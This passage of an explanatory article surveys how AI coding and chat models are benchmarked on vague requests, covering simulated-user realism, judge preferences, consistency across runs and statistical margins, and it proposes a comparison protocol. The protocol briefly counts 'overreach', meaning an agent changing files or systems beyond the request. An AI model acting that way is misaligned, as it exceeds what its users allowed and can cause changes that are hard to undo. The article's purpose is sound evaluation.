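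LHAW controls exactly which details are missing, but it uses a model to select them, and the selection favours important details that an agent can't guess. People leave details out for other reasons, often because the details seem obvious. Kim and colleagues came closer to real use by matching their task families to what developers leave out, although they still used a model to write the realistic versions.

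*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, uses real requests word for word. It finds sessions in which a developer sent Meta's coding assistant a single request and the resulting code was merged. It then removes that code from the current version of the project, gives the original request to a new agent, and runs tests that fail without the change. The requests differ a lot from bug reports. Many use internal names without explaining them, and one developer asks for a broken search filter to work the same way as the code in another file.

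Naturally worded requests may still be less vague than typical ones. The filters reduced tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks and removed many of the requests that would have been most useful for studying vagueness. Jha and colleagues excluded changes that took more than one conversation, partly to ensure that requests were complete enough to grade. If a request was so vague that the assistant misunderstood it on the first attempt, the developer would probably have sent a second message, and the task would have been excluded. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark probably favours clearer requests. The assistant also wrote part of the accepted code, so the tests could favour models that write code in similar ways.

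Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about a point of one another, which is less than the variation between runs. The benchmark has no fuller version of each request, so we can't tell how much the details developers left out lowered any model's score.

### How realistic simulated users are

Tests that let a model ask questions usually rely on simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shopping tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

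They then repeated 18 of the tasks with real people in place of the simulated customers. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never solved in five simulated attempts to those it always solved. The agent therefore averaged 50% with simulated customers, and it averaged 45.2% with participants in the United States. These averages are close only because large errors cancelled out. With real people, the agent solved 30.8% of the tasks it had never solved in simulation, but only 39.0% of the tasks it had solved 60% of the time.

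Some of the first difference is probably luck, since an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck is a weaker explanation for the second difference, although three tasks per level is a very small sample.

Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons than conversations with real people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. With simulated customers, the agent was at fault in 49% and the customer in 40%. With real people, the agent was at fault in 24% and the customer in 62%, often because the person misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A model that is good at helping confused people recover would therefore gain less from this skill in simulation. Average scores can also hide differences between groups of users. The agent succeeded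 on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Zhou and colleagues compared people with 31 simulators on all 165 of τ-bench's shopping and airline tasks. Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give more details at once and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and realism was hard to add with a prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to act more like the people in their study, some of its habits improved but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. (People scored 92.7 when compared with one another.)

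These studies show that simulators distort success rates, but not that they distort rankings, because each study measured the gap mainly with one agent. Adding 14 points to every model's score would leave the leads unchanged, but such a uniform effect seems unlikely for vague requests. A simulated user who volunteers most of the details leaves little to infer or ask about, which should shrink the lead of a model that does either well. In SWE-Interact, changing the simulator swapped the top two models, although that could have been chance.

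Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. This is a sensible compromise, but their participants were still playing a role from written instructions, so even this approach would not fully reproduce what people leave out when they ask for something they need themselves.

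### Preference votes and missing context

In many chatbot benchmarks, a judge picks the better of two answers. A judge who didn't write the request has to imagine who did and what that person wanted. Malaviya and colleagues measured how much this matters by writing the missing context as questions and answers, such as whether someone who asks about coffee has high blood pressure. They compared three pairs of chatbots under three conditions. The table shows how often judges preferred GPT-4o and how often they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash, in that order. The remaining judgments were ties.

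| Who saw the context | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% vs. 49% | 39% vs. 53% |
| Judges only | 41% vs. 51% | 54% vs. 46% |
| Judges and chatbots | 53% vs. 33% | 68% vs. 32% |

Gemini won when nobody saw the context, and GPT-4o won when everybody did. The last row mostly shows how well the chatbots used details they had been told, which is a different skill from filling gaps. A vague request is more like the middle row, where the chatbots answered without the context. In that condition, the language-model judges changed their favourite in all three pairs of chatbots, while the human judges changed theirs in none.

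The human results come from 100 examples per pair and condition, so Gemini's initial nine-point lead could easily be chance. Malaviya and colleagues also made up the contexts, so an answer written without seeing the context might fit it only by luck. A test that accepts only one result has the same problem. Still, context made the judges agree more often, and they cited style as a reason for their choice 5–7 percentage points less often.

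The best judge of an answer to a vague request is the person who sent the request. Sites like LMArena benefit from this because people there vote on answers to their own prompts, though many of those prompts may be meant to test the models rather than to meet a real need.

### Success every time

Average scores don't show whether a user can rely on a good result from the next request. If a model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts 88% of the time, but in all three only 13% of the time. Benchmarks that report how often a model succeeds at least once, as LHAW does, make models look much more dependable than they would seem to someone who sends a request once.

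*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. Their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, so models within two points of each other on single tries were up to 12 points apart on consistency. With only 136 groups, each consistency score is uncertain by about four to seven points.

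This is a kind of hidden gap, but it doesn't directly measure how models handle vague requests, because the questions are complete. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also built the groups from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the models would probably be more consistent on typical easy questions.

AM-Bench offers a more direct comparison because its prompts were underspecified. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, but it almost disappeared when all three attempts had to succeed. A test should require every attempt to succeed, not just to agree with the others, since a model can misread a prompt the same way each time.

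### A protocol for comparing models

A fair test of the claim would combine these methods:

1. Collect short requests from people doing their own work. Before they see any results, have them write down what they would insist on and which results they would accept. Each task then has a real vague version and a full one. If only benchmark tasks are available, remove details as often as real users omit them. For bug fixes, Kim and colleagues gave the problem alone in 74% of tasks and added minor context in the other 26%.
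2. Choose the tasks without looking at how the tested models perform on them, or discard the runs used for choosing.
3. Run every model on both versions at least three times, in the same framework and with the same limits. Jha and colleagues found that adding project notes raised success by 6.4 points in a simple framework but not at all in a better one, so a change of framework could easily pass for a difference between models.
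4. Run the vague version again with questions allowed and the same instruction about when to ask.
5. Grade the work against the results that the requester would accept, and record clearly reported assumptions separately.
6. Count questions, cost and overreach separately from success. To detect overreach, compare the system before and after each run, as Ji and colleagues did.
7. Repeat a sample of the conversations with real people.

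The test also needs enough tasks. Suppose two models each attempt 75 tasks once and get the same result on 60 of them. On the other 15, model A alone succeeds nine times and model B alone succeeds six times, so A leads by three tasks, or four percentage points. If the models were equally good, each of those 15 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen 61% of the time. A would have to win 12 of the 15, for a lead of 12 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

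The next table extends the example to larger tests, assuming that two close competitors get different results on 20% of the tasks, with one run each. The last column is the relevant one for the growing-lead version. It gives an upper estimate, because using the same tasks for both versions should reduce the uncertainty.

| Number of task families | 95% margin on a lead | 95% margin on a change in lead |
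|---|---|---|
| 75 | ±10 points | up to ±14 points |
| 381 | ±4.5 points | up to ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | up to ±4 points |
| 1,700 | ±2 points | up to ±3 points |

A test would need about 1,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point lead. Running each task more times reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs, so it can't make up for a small or unusual set of tasks.

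In Kim and colleagues' results, DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over MiniMax M3 fell by 4.0 points. The published spread between runs gives that fall a margin of about ±3 points, excluding uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The same calculation gives margins of ±4 points for DeepSeek's retention and ±6 for MiniMax's, both larger than the three-point difference between them. To include the uncertainty from task choice, researchers can draw whole task families at random, with repeats, from those they tested and recalculate the result. They can do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

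A finished comparison might look like this. The numbers are invented, with margins close to what 1,000 families and three runs would give.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, full prompt | 70% | 60% | 10 ± 2.5 points |
| Success, vague request | 60% | 48% | 12 ± 2.5 points |
| Retention | 86% | 80% | 6 ± 5 points |
| Vague request, success in all three runs | 49% | 33% | 16 points |
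| Success, vague request with questions allowed | 66% | 60% | 6 ± 2.5 points |
| Questions per task, when allowed | 0.4 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| Cost per task, vague request | $2.10 | $0.90 | $1.20 |
| Vague requests with overreach | 3% | 6% | −3 points |

A is clearly the better model for vague requests, but most of its lead was already there with full prompts. The lead grew by only two points when the prompts were vague, with a margin of error of up to 3.5, so the results don't establish that vagueness widens it. The difference in retention is slightly larger than its margin of error, which is weak evidence that A is better at filling gaps.

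A developer who is happy to answer a question or two might still choose B, because when it can ask questions it does as well as A does without asking, at less than half the price. Someone who wants to hand over the work and leave would probably pay for A, especially if the agent can change files that are hard to restore.
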